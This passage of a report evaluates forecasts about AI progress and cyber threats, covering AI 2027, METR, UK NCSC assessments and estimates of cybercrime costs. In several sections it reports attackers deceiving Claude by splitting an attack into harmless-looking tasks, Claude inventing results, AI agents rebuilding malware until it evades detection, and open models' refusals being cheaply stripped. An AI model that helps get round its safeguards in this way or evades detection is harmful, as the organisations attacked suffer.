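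t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However large n gets, t never reaches 45 months, so the curve predicts that AI will be able to do tasks of unlimited length in under four years. As titotal points out, this would be true even if AI could initially do only a nanosecond's worth of work, because the date depends only on the 4.5 months and the 10%. The authors had given no range of uncertainty for the 10%.

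AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the idea that an AI's time horizon could be unlimited. It measures a task's length by how long a person would take, so an AI that is better than people at everything could complete tasks of any length. This is a good argument that the time-horizon curve must eventually shoot upwards, but it doesn't show that this will happen within four years. AI Futures Project now thinks it should have given the accelerating curve more weight.

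They did accept other criticisms, and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. Fixing the problems the two found, along with some smaller ones, moved the median date for a superhuman coder in this part of the model from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's assumptions. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Lifland's own median when AI 2027 came out was already 2030, because he suspected that the model had missed something, so the errors weakened the case for 2027 more than they did his own forecast.

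A graph that the authors shared with the public also did not match the path their model implied for a superhuman coder in March 2027. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project found that time horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but 1.04 times the pace of the correct one. The authors can reasonably use the correct curve to update their forecasts, but a fair test of the warning policymakers received should use the 0.66 figure, because they saw the published curve.

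By August 2026 the authors were writing of "huge weaknesses" in the time-horizon method, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If u is the current speed-up, Kokotajlo's estimates are that u − 1 doubles every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The wait is then

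5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1)) months

With Kokotajlo's estimate of u = 2, the wait is about 21 months, until May 2028. But a METR study had found speed-ups as low as 1.04, which would make the wait about 44 months, until spring 2030. METR thought its figure was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that sometimes made them work without it. Still, disagreement about how useful AI is today changes the date by nearly two years.

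### The reversal of November 2026

The authors' largest change came in November 2026, after METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had in the past, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

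Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure. In February, research speed-up had been one of the measures most clearly behind the scenario. Less than three months before the new estimate, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible.

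The update reports that all its authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. With such a system, a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

These forecasts depend heavily on one uncertain estimate. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's figure for the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, a total of 2 gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7, in line with the reported figure, but a total of 1.4 gives only about 1.3. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what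 METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

Even Mowshowitz (2026), a sympathetic reader, thinks the authors may have gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also argues that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since AI companies had already described how fast they were moving.

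Kokotajlo's forecasts moved two and a half years later and then back again within 20 months. Revising a date in response to evidence is good forecasting, but a government can't rebuild its plans every time a forecast moves that much. Anyone who dismissed the scenario in January because its lead author had "delayed" it was relying on a forecast that lasted about three months.

### AI as a normal technology

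The best-known opposing view, *AI as Normal Technology*, also dates from April 2025. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. A new ability has to become a useful product, and then people have to reorganise their work around it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, caution slows adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control of AI through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and regulation. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than take drastic action against a hypothetical superintelligence.

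Events outside the AI companies have so far mostly fitted the view that AI will change the economy slowly. Todd, who compared forecasters' records, thinks those who expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now were right. Naam found that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than its test scores suggest. AI companies' revenue fits this view less well, since OpenAI's was slightly ahead of even AI 2027's forecast at the end of 2025.

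METR's findings are a more serious challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect progress to run into bottlenecks outside the laboratory. AI 2027 depends on AI speeding up its own development, and according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic from continuing over the next year. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that AI spreads most easily in an AI company, because its staff are experts and a failed experiment hurts nobody. A hospital can't adopt new tools so freely. Both views could therefore look right for another year or two, with rapid change inside the laboratories and much slower change elsewhere.

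The accuracy of AI 2027 and the "normal technology" view is difficult to compare, because the latter makes few predictions with dates and numbers. A claim that change will take decades can't be proven wrong by 2027 unless something dramatic happens. AI 2027 has more recorded misses partly because its predictions are more specific and so easier to get wrong.

### Planning without a date

The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, on which Kokotajlo and Narayanan both gave feedback, offers officials a way to use scenarios without settling this dispute. It sorts forecasting signals by how far officials can rely on them. Sarma and colleagues see predictive value in trends in computing power and investors' spending, and in how regularly models have improved with scale. They put much less trust in specific AGI dates than in the general movement towards earlier ones, because specific dates depend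 heavily on definitions and methods. In the survey whose median for human-level AI was 2047, the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Reframing a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

They therefore advise governments to treat AGI forecasts as planning scenarios. Defence officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is, and AI 2027 made the same comparison when it came out. A ministry could then use the story to test whether it would know what to do if AI began to automate AI research, whatever year that happened. It would still need a rough probability to decide how much to spend, since preparing for every plausible scenario would cost too much.

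Sarma and colleagues also recommend choosing in advance what evidence would make officials reconsider their plans. Their examples include AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Officials could respond to such signs without accepting any particular forecast date, but AI companies hold much of the evidence. METR got unusually good access to Anthropic and still could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. A government that relies on such triggers may therefore need the legal power to inspect the data.

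## How official assessments of AI threats have turned out

Government analysts can draw on classified intelligence, so their warnings about AI ought to be better informed than most. Two British assessments of AI threats made forecasts for periods that have now ended. Most of their claims were right or nearly right, but the most confident ones were so broad that hardly anything could have proved them wrong. Where the analysts seem to have been wrong, they underestimated AI.

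### Eight claims whose dates have passed

In October 2023, UK government analysts assessed the risks up to 2025 from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In January 2024, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) assessed how AI would affect cyber attacks over the following two years. The table lists five claims from the 2023 assessment and three from the NCSC's, with ranges from the official probability yardstick.

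| Claim | Range | Outcome | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: open models "highly unlikely" to be more capable than leading commercial ones by 2025 | 10–20% | They stayed behind | Yes |
| 2023: AI "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025" | 25–35% | Humans still made key decisions | Yes |
| 2023: "unlikely" that the pace of development will slow | 25–35% | No sign of slowing | Only after choosing a measure |
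| 2023: criminals "less likely" to create novel malware with AI | None | A criminal was selling AI-built ransomware by January 2025 | No |
| 2023: unanticipated threats will "almost certainly" emerge | 95–100% | Probably true | No |
| 2024: AI will "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks | 95–100% | Probably true, by an unknown amount | No |
| 2024: sophisticated uses "highly likely" to be restricted to skilled, well-resourced actors | 80–90% | True at first, then doubtful | Only after choosing an end date |
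| 2024: no significant breakthrough in transformative AI | None (an assumption) | Fast progress, but no agreed breakthrough | No |

The claim about open models, which anyone can download and modify, held up well. The AI Security Institute reported that the gap between them and proprietary models had narrowed over two years but was still four to eight months. The forecast was fairly safe, because the same analysts expected money, researchers and computing power to stay concentrated in private companies. It also omitted a risk that matters to ministers, which is that criminals soon get nearly the best AI without its safeguards. The gap is only a few months, and the institute found that people can cheaply remove an open model's trained refusals.

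Progress did not slow on the institute's tests. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour, but by mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. The length of the cyber tasks they could complete doubled at least every eight months or so. The analysts did not define pace, so a sceptic could still choose a different measure, such as AI's effect on the economy.

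### How close AI came to hacking by itself

The judgement about automated hacking was only narrowly right. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group told Claude it worked for legitimate security firms, and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

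Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. People also chose the targets and decided which data to keep. They had to check Claude's work because it sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

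Tests by the AI Security Institute also suggest that full automation was still some way off in 2025. In a simulated network, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages of a nine-stage attack, but rarely completed the other two. The 2023 judgement scores 0.09 if "unlikely" is taken as 30%, the midpoint of its range. A reader who took "fully" to mean "mostly" would count the forecast as wrong and score it 0.49.

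### Who could use AI for advanced attacks

The NCSC's most questionable forecast was that only actors with good training data, expertise and resources would make sophisticated use of AI. Its analysts also thought that any help AI gave with malware would be limited, and "highly likely" to benefit only people who were already capable.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal who built ransomware with Claude and sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently couldn't write or repair its most important parts without AI. Another criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Claude helped choose which data to take and worked out how much to demand. Anthropic calls this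 second criminal sophisticated, so the case fits the NCSC's forecast better than the first does, but it also thinks such an attack would have needed a team without AI.

Whether the forecast failed depends on when it ended. The NCSC's analysts wrote of "the next two years" in some places and "to 2025" in others. If "to 2025" means until the end of 2024, the forecast looks right, because the ransomware seller's first known advertisement dates from January 2025. If the forecast ran for the full two years, it looks wrong. The midpoint of "highly likely" is 85%, so the Brier score would be

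(0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225 if the claim was true, or (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225 if it was false.

The first score is excellent, and the second is almost three times as bad as the score for answering 50%. The analysts could easily have given a precise end date, which would have made clear which score is correct.

The NCSC can also point to a table in the same assessment that rated how much AI would help different attackers. According to the table, the least skilled would get a "moderate uplift" in tools such as malware, from a low base. This is hard to reconcile with the statement in the text that only capable actors would benefit, so defenders and critics of the assessment can each quote part of it in support.

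The forecast proved more accurate than the reasoning behind it. The analysts believed that attackers would need high-quality data to train AI for sophisticated work. The Chinese group instead used a commercial model and mostly open-source security tools, and put its own effort into connecting them. In a later study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that the ability to orchestrate AI, rather than technical skill, now separated high-risk from low-risk actors.

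The NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" that expertise and data "may" matter less as better models spread. This was probably its most useful warning, but the NCSC gave it a probability of only 40–50%, and the word "may" weakened it further.

### What the attack statistics can and can't show

The NCSC's broadest claim was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks by early 2026. Its own statistics seem the obvious way to check this. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* (2025) gives the figures for the year to August 2025 and the number of significant incidents the year before. Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) gives the latest figures.

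| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | About the same as in 2025 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

(The comparison of support in 2024 and 2025 comes from Pinsent Masons' *UK cyber watchdog sounds preparation warning after sharp rise in significant attacks*.)

The number of serious incidents does not show whether the forecast was right. It had more than doubled by October 2025, which might have seemed to vindicate the forecast, but a year later it had fallen by 61% to below its 2024 level, which might have made the forecast look like a false alarm. The totals do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not, and they include only incidents that the NCSC heard about. The forecast was also about AI's contribution, so it could be true even in a year when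 attacks fell, if they would have fallen further without AI.

The figures are a reason to doubt any large effect. The number of incidents needing support barely changed between 2024 and 2025, so the rise was in severity rather than volume. Constantin reports that most successful attacks in the latest year still relied on familiar methods, such as exploiting known software flaws, stealing passwords and tricking people. AI can help with all of these, which fits the British analysts' view that it would mainly strengthen existing threats.

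Later in 2024, without waiting for better evidence, the NCSC issued a press release that stated in the present tense that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. The release then referred to the NCSC's January assessment, and a reader could easily have mistaken that forecast for evidence that the increase had already happened.

### Why the safest claims were the hardest to test

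In the key judgements of the NCSC's 2024 and 2025 assessments, nine of the 14 probability terms are "almost certain" or "almost certainly". All nine judgements concern a direction or a general need, such as more effective attacks or improved tools for criminals, and none gives an amount. The forecast of more effective attacks would therefore be correct whether AI made them 1% more effective or ten times more effective.

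An agency could get a very high average score for accuracy by making many such claims, but its readers would learn little about the size of the threat. The problem is mostly vagueness, not confidence. In 2023 the UK government's analysts also wrote that larger and better language models would almost certainly be released. Anyone could check that prediction, but few people doubted it.

The 2023 assessment's prediction that unanticipated threats would emerge is almost impossible to prove wrong. For example, North Korean workers used Claude to pass technical interviews and keep remote jobs at large American companies, earning money for their government. A generous scorer could count this scheme as an unanticipated threat because the assessment does not mention it, but a stricter one could point out that the assessment lists fraud and impersonation, and that the scheme began before such AI existed.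 The prediction gave ministers reason to expect surprises, but no way to prepare for any particular one.

Other claims were hard to prove wrong because they had no clear probability. One called novel malware "less likely", a term that is not on the yardstick. The analysts had just called it "highly likely" that AI would increase scams, fraud and ransomware, so they may only have meant that novel malware was less probable than that, which would allow a probability as high as 75%. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the 832 banned accounts had used AI to write malware. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because most of the period studied came after the forecast's deadline, nobody has shown how much of the malware was novel, and all the accounts had been banned for cyber misuse.

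The NCSC's analysts can also defend their forecast on the grounds that it assumed no significant breakthrough. They warned that a breakthrough could greatly affect malware and the discovery of unknown flaws, and advised keeping the assumption under review. That was good advice, but they did not say what would count as a breakthrough. In 2025 the AI Security Institute tested the first model able to complete any cyber tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. If that counts, the forecast's mistakes are excusable because its conditions no longer held, but they are not excusable if only human-level AI counts.

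### Whether the errors ran towards alarm or caution

None of the eight claims turned out to be clearly too alarming, and the apparent errors were underestimates of what attackers could do with AI. For example, the NCSC expected AI to give skilled attackers "minimal" help, and novices none, with moving between computers inside a network. By September 2025, the Chinese group was using Claude to do much of this work, testing stolen passwords across victims' systems.

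This may have an institutional cause. The 2023 assessment ends by warning that "disproportionate public anxiety" could stop people from adopting AI, which would mean losing some of its benefits. Officials who worry about frightening the public have a reason to choose the milder of two plausible judgements. But officials may simply have underestimated AI, as most forecasters tended to at the time.

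Much of the evidence that threats were underestimated comes from Anthropic, which sees only the misuse of its own models and publishes the most notable cases. It also sells AI for cyber defence, so it gains if customers believe that attackers have become more capable. The published cases are good evidence that a kind of misuse is possible, but they don't reliably show how often it happens.

If the assessments misjudged the harm from AI, it is not known whether they overestimated or underestimated it. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies are fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel patched more than a thousand in one month. Experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attackers exploiting such flaws. The analysts may have underestimated what AI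 would do and still overestimated the damage.

### The assessment to 2027

Some forecasts in the NCSC's May 2025 assessment already look correct. The analysts thought it highly likely that skilled attackers would use AI by 2027 to evade detection and work on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that did so by August 2026. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it.

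The NCSC also thought it highly likely that AI would bring hacking tools to a wider range of attackers. Anthropic found that the methods of the 2025 Chinese operation had spread to every type of actor it investigated, including lone individuals. One criminal group took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

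The NCSC's forecast that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" by 2027 is still open. According to Anthropic, people were still choosing targets and reviewing the stolen data in 2026. But the NCSC also stated without qualification that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". This is inconsistent with the forecast, because "unlikely" leaves a 25–35% chance that nobody will need to. The statement is also more doubtful than the forecast, because Anthropic found that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. People remain involved, but they may not need much skill.

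It is harder to say whether the NCSC identified the most important danger. It expected the most significant development to come from AI that finds and exploits software flaws, and the surge in patches supports this. But Anthropic thinks the greater risk is that AI speeds up every stage of an attack, from choosing victims to sorting stolen data. Nobody said how to measure significance, so both could claim to be right.

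The analysts added that "technical surprise is likely". This warning is honest, since a forecast may soon be out of date. It also protects the analysts, because any large error elsewhere in the assessment would count as a surprise they had predicted.

NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* has since extended the horizon to 2028. One forecast in the agency's 2026 annual review is much easier to check than most of its predecessors because it specifies an event, a date and a probability. Constantin reports that the NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. If no such attack occurs, the midpoint of the "highly likely" range will score 0.72. Somebody will still have to decide how much AI makes malware "AI-powered", and whether "by 2028" includes that year.

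### How the probabilities changed on the way to the public

Most people hear about these assessments through headlines and speeches, which often change how likely the threats sound. The NCSC announced its 2024 assessment with a headline about AI raising the global ransomware threat. Its analysts had called it only "likely" that AI would contribute to that threat, and had reserved "almost certainly" for the vaguer claim about attacks in general. The headline featured one of the less certain judgements, probably because ransomware is easier to picture.

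Rewording can weaken a warning as well as strengthen it. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the 2025 assessment, said that AI "is going to increase" the frequency and intensity of attacks, leaving out the small doubt in "almost certainly". Tech Monitor, which quoted him, reported that AI would "likely" improve attackers' ability to exploit known flaws by 2027, where the analysts had written "almost certainly". Anyone applying the yardstick to the news story would have put the probability at 55–75% instead of at least 95%.

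Speeches can also be harder to score than the assessments behind them. In November 2026 the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" is not a term on the yardstick, and "coming months" gives no end date. The warning came with statistics showing that serious incidents had just fallen by more than half. It could still be right, because the number of newly discovered flaws could be a better guide to next year's incidents than last year's attacks. But if incidents do not rise, Horne will still be able to defend the warning, because he described the rise only as a prospect.

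### Reporting disagreement instead of odds

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises research for governments. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. Both mostly describe what experts disagree about and do not attach a standard probability to each danger. According to the 2025 edition, some experts thought a loss of control over AI within the next several years was implausible, while others thought it was likely.

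Similarly, the 2025 assessment said that AI could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. The 2026 assessment considered it plausible that progress to 2030 would slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate. These statements cover practically every outcome, so nobody can score them for accuracy. They may still describe the state of knowledge better than a single probability would, particularly when experts' estimates are far apart, but they give a minister little help in deciding how much to spend on precautions.

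The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may adopt measures that prove unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late. This description is fair, but a government can't use it to judge which mistake is more likely.

### The Gladstone report

*Defense in Depth*, a report that the US State Department commissioned from the consultancy Gladstone AI, was much closer to an alarm. It appeared in March 2024 with a notice that it did not represent the government's views. After speaking to more than 200 people, Gladstone recommended making it illegal to train AI models with more than a set amount of computing power.

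Of four claims that featured in news coverage of the report, only one can be scored so far:

- Advanced AI could, in the worst case, threaten humanity with extinction. "Could" fits any outcome.
- Advanced AI could destabilise global security much as nuclear weapons did. This has no date, probability or measure.
- The leading AI companies expected human-level AI by about the end of the decade. The companies' forecast can't be marked until then, and Gladstone's authors were only reporting it.
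- Staff at AI companies privately put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" in 2024 at between 4% and 20%. No such incident is known to have happened.

The staff estimates gave a date and probabilities, so they can be scored. Their scores, between 0.002 and 0.04, are good but reveal little, because someone who had put the chance at zero would have done slightly better. The Gladstone report warned that the estimates were informal and probably biased. A reader who remembers only that insiders feared a catastrophe in 2024 may count it as a false alarm, although even the most worried of them put the chance at only 20%.

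The proposed limit on computing power depended mainly on the claims about extinction and global security, which cannot be checked by waiting for a particular date to pass. A legislator in 2026 would therefore still have to judge it almost entirely on its arguments, as in 2024.

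## How figures for money and jobs lost to AI have held up

Forecasts of money or jobs lost to AI are often hard to check, even though they should be easier to check than claims about extinction. Often nobody measures the losses they describe, so the forecast date can pass without anyone learning whether the figure was right. Some figures are also poorly calculated. The most famous figure for cybercrime starts from a bad baseline, and many figures for jobs count every exposed job as already lost and ignore what would have happened without AI.

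### How $3 trillion became $10.5 trillion

Morgan (2020), in *Cybercrime To Cost The World $10.5 Trillion Annually By 2025*, made a forecast that people still quote in discussions of AI and hacking. Steve Morgan founded Cybersecurity Ventures, which publishes research and news about the security industry. He expected cybercrime to cost $6 trillion in 2021 and the cost to grow by 15% a year, which gives

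6 × 1.15⁴ = 10.5

The arithmetic is correct, but Morgan explains the estimate in only one sentence, which cites past figures, more hacking by states and gangs, and a growing number of targets. The $6 trillion was itself a forecast that the company made in 2016, starting from a cost of $3 trillion in 2015, according to *Cybercrime Damages $6 Trillion By 2021* (Morgan, 2017).

In *Say $6 Trillion Again ... I DARE you*, Warner (2021) traced the $3 trillion to a World Economic Forum report written with the consultancy McKinsey. Cybersecurity Ventures had cited a Microsoft blog post, which credited the Forum. The Forum had warned that if attackers outpaced defenders, new regulations and company policies could slow innovation, with a total economic impact of around $3 trillion. Warner reads this as value that technologies such as cloud computing might fail to create over the six years to 2020,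 or about $500 billion a year. The $3 trillion was later presented as the cost of crime in one year.

Another of the company's forecasts should have raised doubts about the $6 trillion figure. The company expected ransomware, which it called the fastest-growing type of cybercrime, to cost $20 billion in 2021. Other kinds of cybercrime would have had to cost about 300 times as much for the total to reach $6 trillion.

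In 2025, the company did not report a measured cost. Braue (2025), in *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031*, repeated the $10.5 trillion as a prediction for that year and used it as the baseline for the next forecast. Forecasts can be extended this way indefinitely if the outcome is never measured. The expected growth rate fell from 15% to 2.5%, partly on the grounds that the amount of money available to steal is limited. At the old rate, the forecast for 2031 would have been about $24 trillion.

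### An estimate built from surveys

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), by researchers at the AI governance organisation GovAI, gives a much lower estimate of about $500 billion a year. This includes about $200 billion in losses to individuals, another $200 billion in losses to businesses and public bodies, and about $100 billion in spending on defence against cybercrime. The paper also reviews 27 other estimates, which range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions.

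The estimate for businesses starts with a British government survey of 2,180 firms. In the previous year, 43% had experienced a breach or attack, and 16% of those had suffered some harm, such as stolen money or lost files. The worst incident cost each harmed firm £8,260 on average. Multiplying these figures and converting to dollars gives an average of about $726 for every business in the country, including those that lost nothing. The estimate for individuals comes from a survey of about 10,000 American adults, who reported average losses of $49 from six kinds of cybercrime.

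| Step | Businesses | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $726 | $49 |
| Missing losses | × 3 for other incidents | ÷ 0.3 for other kinds of crime |
| Other adjustments | × 1.8 for the public sector | × 1.25 for inflation |
| Number in the country | 1.4 million | 267 million |
| Scaling to the world economy | × 32 | × 3.8 |
| Result | about $176 billion | about $207 billion |

The defence figure starts from sales of security products and services, which market researchers put at roughly $200 billion a year. Some of that money pays for cleaning up after attacks, a cost the business estimate already includes. Nobody knows how much, so Lukosiute and colleagues assumed it was half.

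They acknowledge that several of these numbers are guesses. The survey asked only about each firm's worst incident, and the factor of three is their judgement of how much the other incidents add. If the worst incident were the only costly one, the business total would be about $59 billion. If all of the roughly 20 attacks that an affected firm reports in a year were as costly as the worst, the total would be about $1.2 trillion. They think the true total is closer to the low end, because a few incidents probably cause most of the damage.

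The figure for individuals has a similar problem. In their table of assumptions, the six kinds made up 14% of cybercrime in 2024, but the calculation uses the older share of 30%. With 14%, losses to individuals would be about $444 billion and the overall total would be closer to $750 billion, which is still within their 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

The estimate also leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations, lost sales and harm to national security. Cybersecurity Ventures includes several of these, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. But for both to be right, the items that GovAI excluded would have to cost about $10 trillion a year, or 20 times everything it counted. Lukosiute and colleagues think the unmeasured harm may well exceed the measured harm, but nobody has produced evidence for a gap of that size.

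### How one answer can add billions

Surveys of losses can be badly wrong even when the sample is well chosen. Florêncio and Herley (2016), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, imagine a survey of 1,000 people in which one person claims to have lost $50,000. That claim raises the average loss by $50, which adds $10 billion to the estimate for a country of 200 million adults, whether or not the claim is true.

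Errors in self-reported losses don't cancel out, because someone who lost nothing can report a loss of $50,000, but nobody can report a loss of less than zero to balance it. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission threw out two doubtful answers from a survey of about 5,000 people on identity theft. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate and tripled it.

Real losses are also very unequal, which makes the problem worse. Florêncio and Herley describe them with a Pareto distribution, in which the worst-hit fraction P of people bears a share W of the total:

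W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

The closer α is to 2, the more concentrated the losses. For American household wealth, α is about 2.32, which gives the richest 1% about a third of the total. A 2007 survey of phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords or bank details, found an average loss of $857 and a median of $200. If losses followed a Pareto distribution with that average and median, 1% of the victims would bear 59% of the losses. Even a large survey may reach only a handful of these people, and one that misses them will underestimate losses.

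GovAI's estimate is less sensitive to a single false answer because its survey of individuals was ten times larger than the one in the example. Even so, one false claim of $50,000 among 10,000 people would add $5 to the average loss and, after all the scaling in the table, about $21 billion to the global figure. The British survey may instead have underestimated losses, because it collected costs from fewer than 80 firms with 250 or more employees and could easily have missed a giant employer with very large losses.

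Companies that sell security software have published some of the least reliable figures. McAfee announced that businesses had lost more than $1 trillion in a year, and politicians repeated such estimates. Treasury & Risk's *What is the real cost of cybercrime* (2012) reported that Purdue University researchers who had helped with the work behind the announcement considered the figure scientifically unsupportable.

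### Damage that could happen

Other estimates in the trillions describe what attackers could destroy. In 2018, researchers at RAND published three models of the global cost of cyber risk, with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues explain that the first two models estimate how much value would be lost if attackers succeeded against everything exposed to them, without including the probability of an attack. The second model treats all assets as exposed, including cornfields.

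The third model takes about 900 recorded incidents, works out what share of its revenue each victim lost, and applies those shares to whole industries. But incidents are usually recorded because they were unusually serious, so the model in effect assumes, roughly, that every company suffers a serious incident each year. The RAND researchers were not trying to measure actual losses, and their work may be useful for planning against the worst case. People who quote $22.5 trillion, about 22% of the world economy, as the yearly cost of cybercrime are misusing the figure.

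The estimate of what cybercrime already costs matters for AI policy because some AI companies have used damage of about $100 billion as a threshold for stronger safeguards. To do that much damage, AI would have to increase cybercrime costs by 20% if they are $500 billion a year, but by only 1% if they are $10.5 trillion. Under the larger estimate, almost any useful AI model might count as catastrophic, and a regulator who believed it would probably either ban too much or stop taking the threshold seriously.

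Even with the better baseline, nobody could see the threshold being crossed, because an increase of $100 billion is small compared with an interval that runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for more direct signs instead, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in whom fraud gangs recruit, and asking a standing panel of experts to judge them. They also point out that AI can help defenders, so it could reduce losses overall.

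### Forecasts of reported losses

The experts on the LEAP panel forecast the losses that victims report to the FBI, a much narrower measure. These losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios. In one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the other it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

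| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Rapid AI progress makes the expected losses 52% higher by 2031. This claim is far more modest than the trillions, and unlike the larger figures, it estimates how much difference AI makes. The FBI publishes the total every year, so people will be able to check the forecast against it.

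The forecasts may be too low. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, and at that rate would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The experts' median forecasts imply growth of about 14% a year if AI progress is slow and about 22% if it is rapid, so they expect growth in losses to slow in either case. They also gave a one-in-four chance of losses of at least $93 billion if progress is rapid. Given how often forecasters have underestimated AI, a policymaker might want to pay more attention to that figure than to the median.

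None of the forecasts can be scored until 2030, not even the figure for 2026, because nobody will know before then which column applies. Scoring them will also take some care, because reported losses can rise when more victims come forward. A former head of the FBI's complaint centre thought that only 10–12% of victims reported their losses in 2016. If that share doubled, the reported total could double without any more crime.

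In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. It would be easy but wrong to quote this as a 62% chance of a $100 billion disaster, because a single train crash could meet the first condition and the forecast doesn't show how much of the 62% comes from events of that size.

### The claim that AI would make 90% of online content

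One of the most repeated figures about AI, on synthetic online content, went through the same process as the $3 trillion. In *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes, the EU police agency Europol wrote that experts estimated "as much as 90%" of online content might be synthetic by 2026. The footnote cites only a 2020 book by Nina Schick, *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) attributed the estimate to Europol itself and dropped "as much as", reporting that 90% of content would be AI-generated.

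The closest available measurement is *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by Graphite, a company that helps businesses appear in search results. Graphite's researchers took a random sample of 55,400 English-language articles from a public archive of the web and ran each through three programs that detect AI writing. In tests, each program wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT's release. The study found that 36% of new articles were written mainly by AI a year after ChatGPT's release, and 48% after two years. The share has stayed at about half since early 2025, and was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

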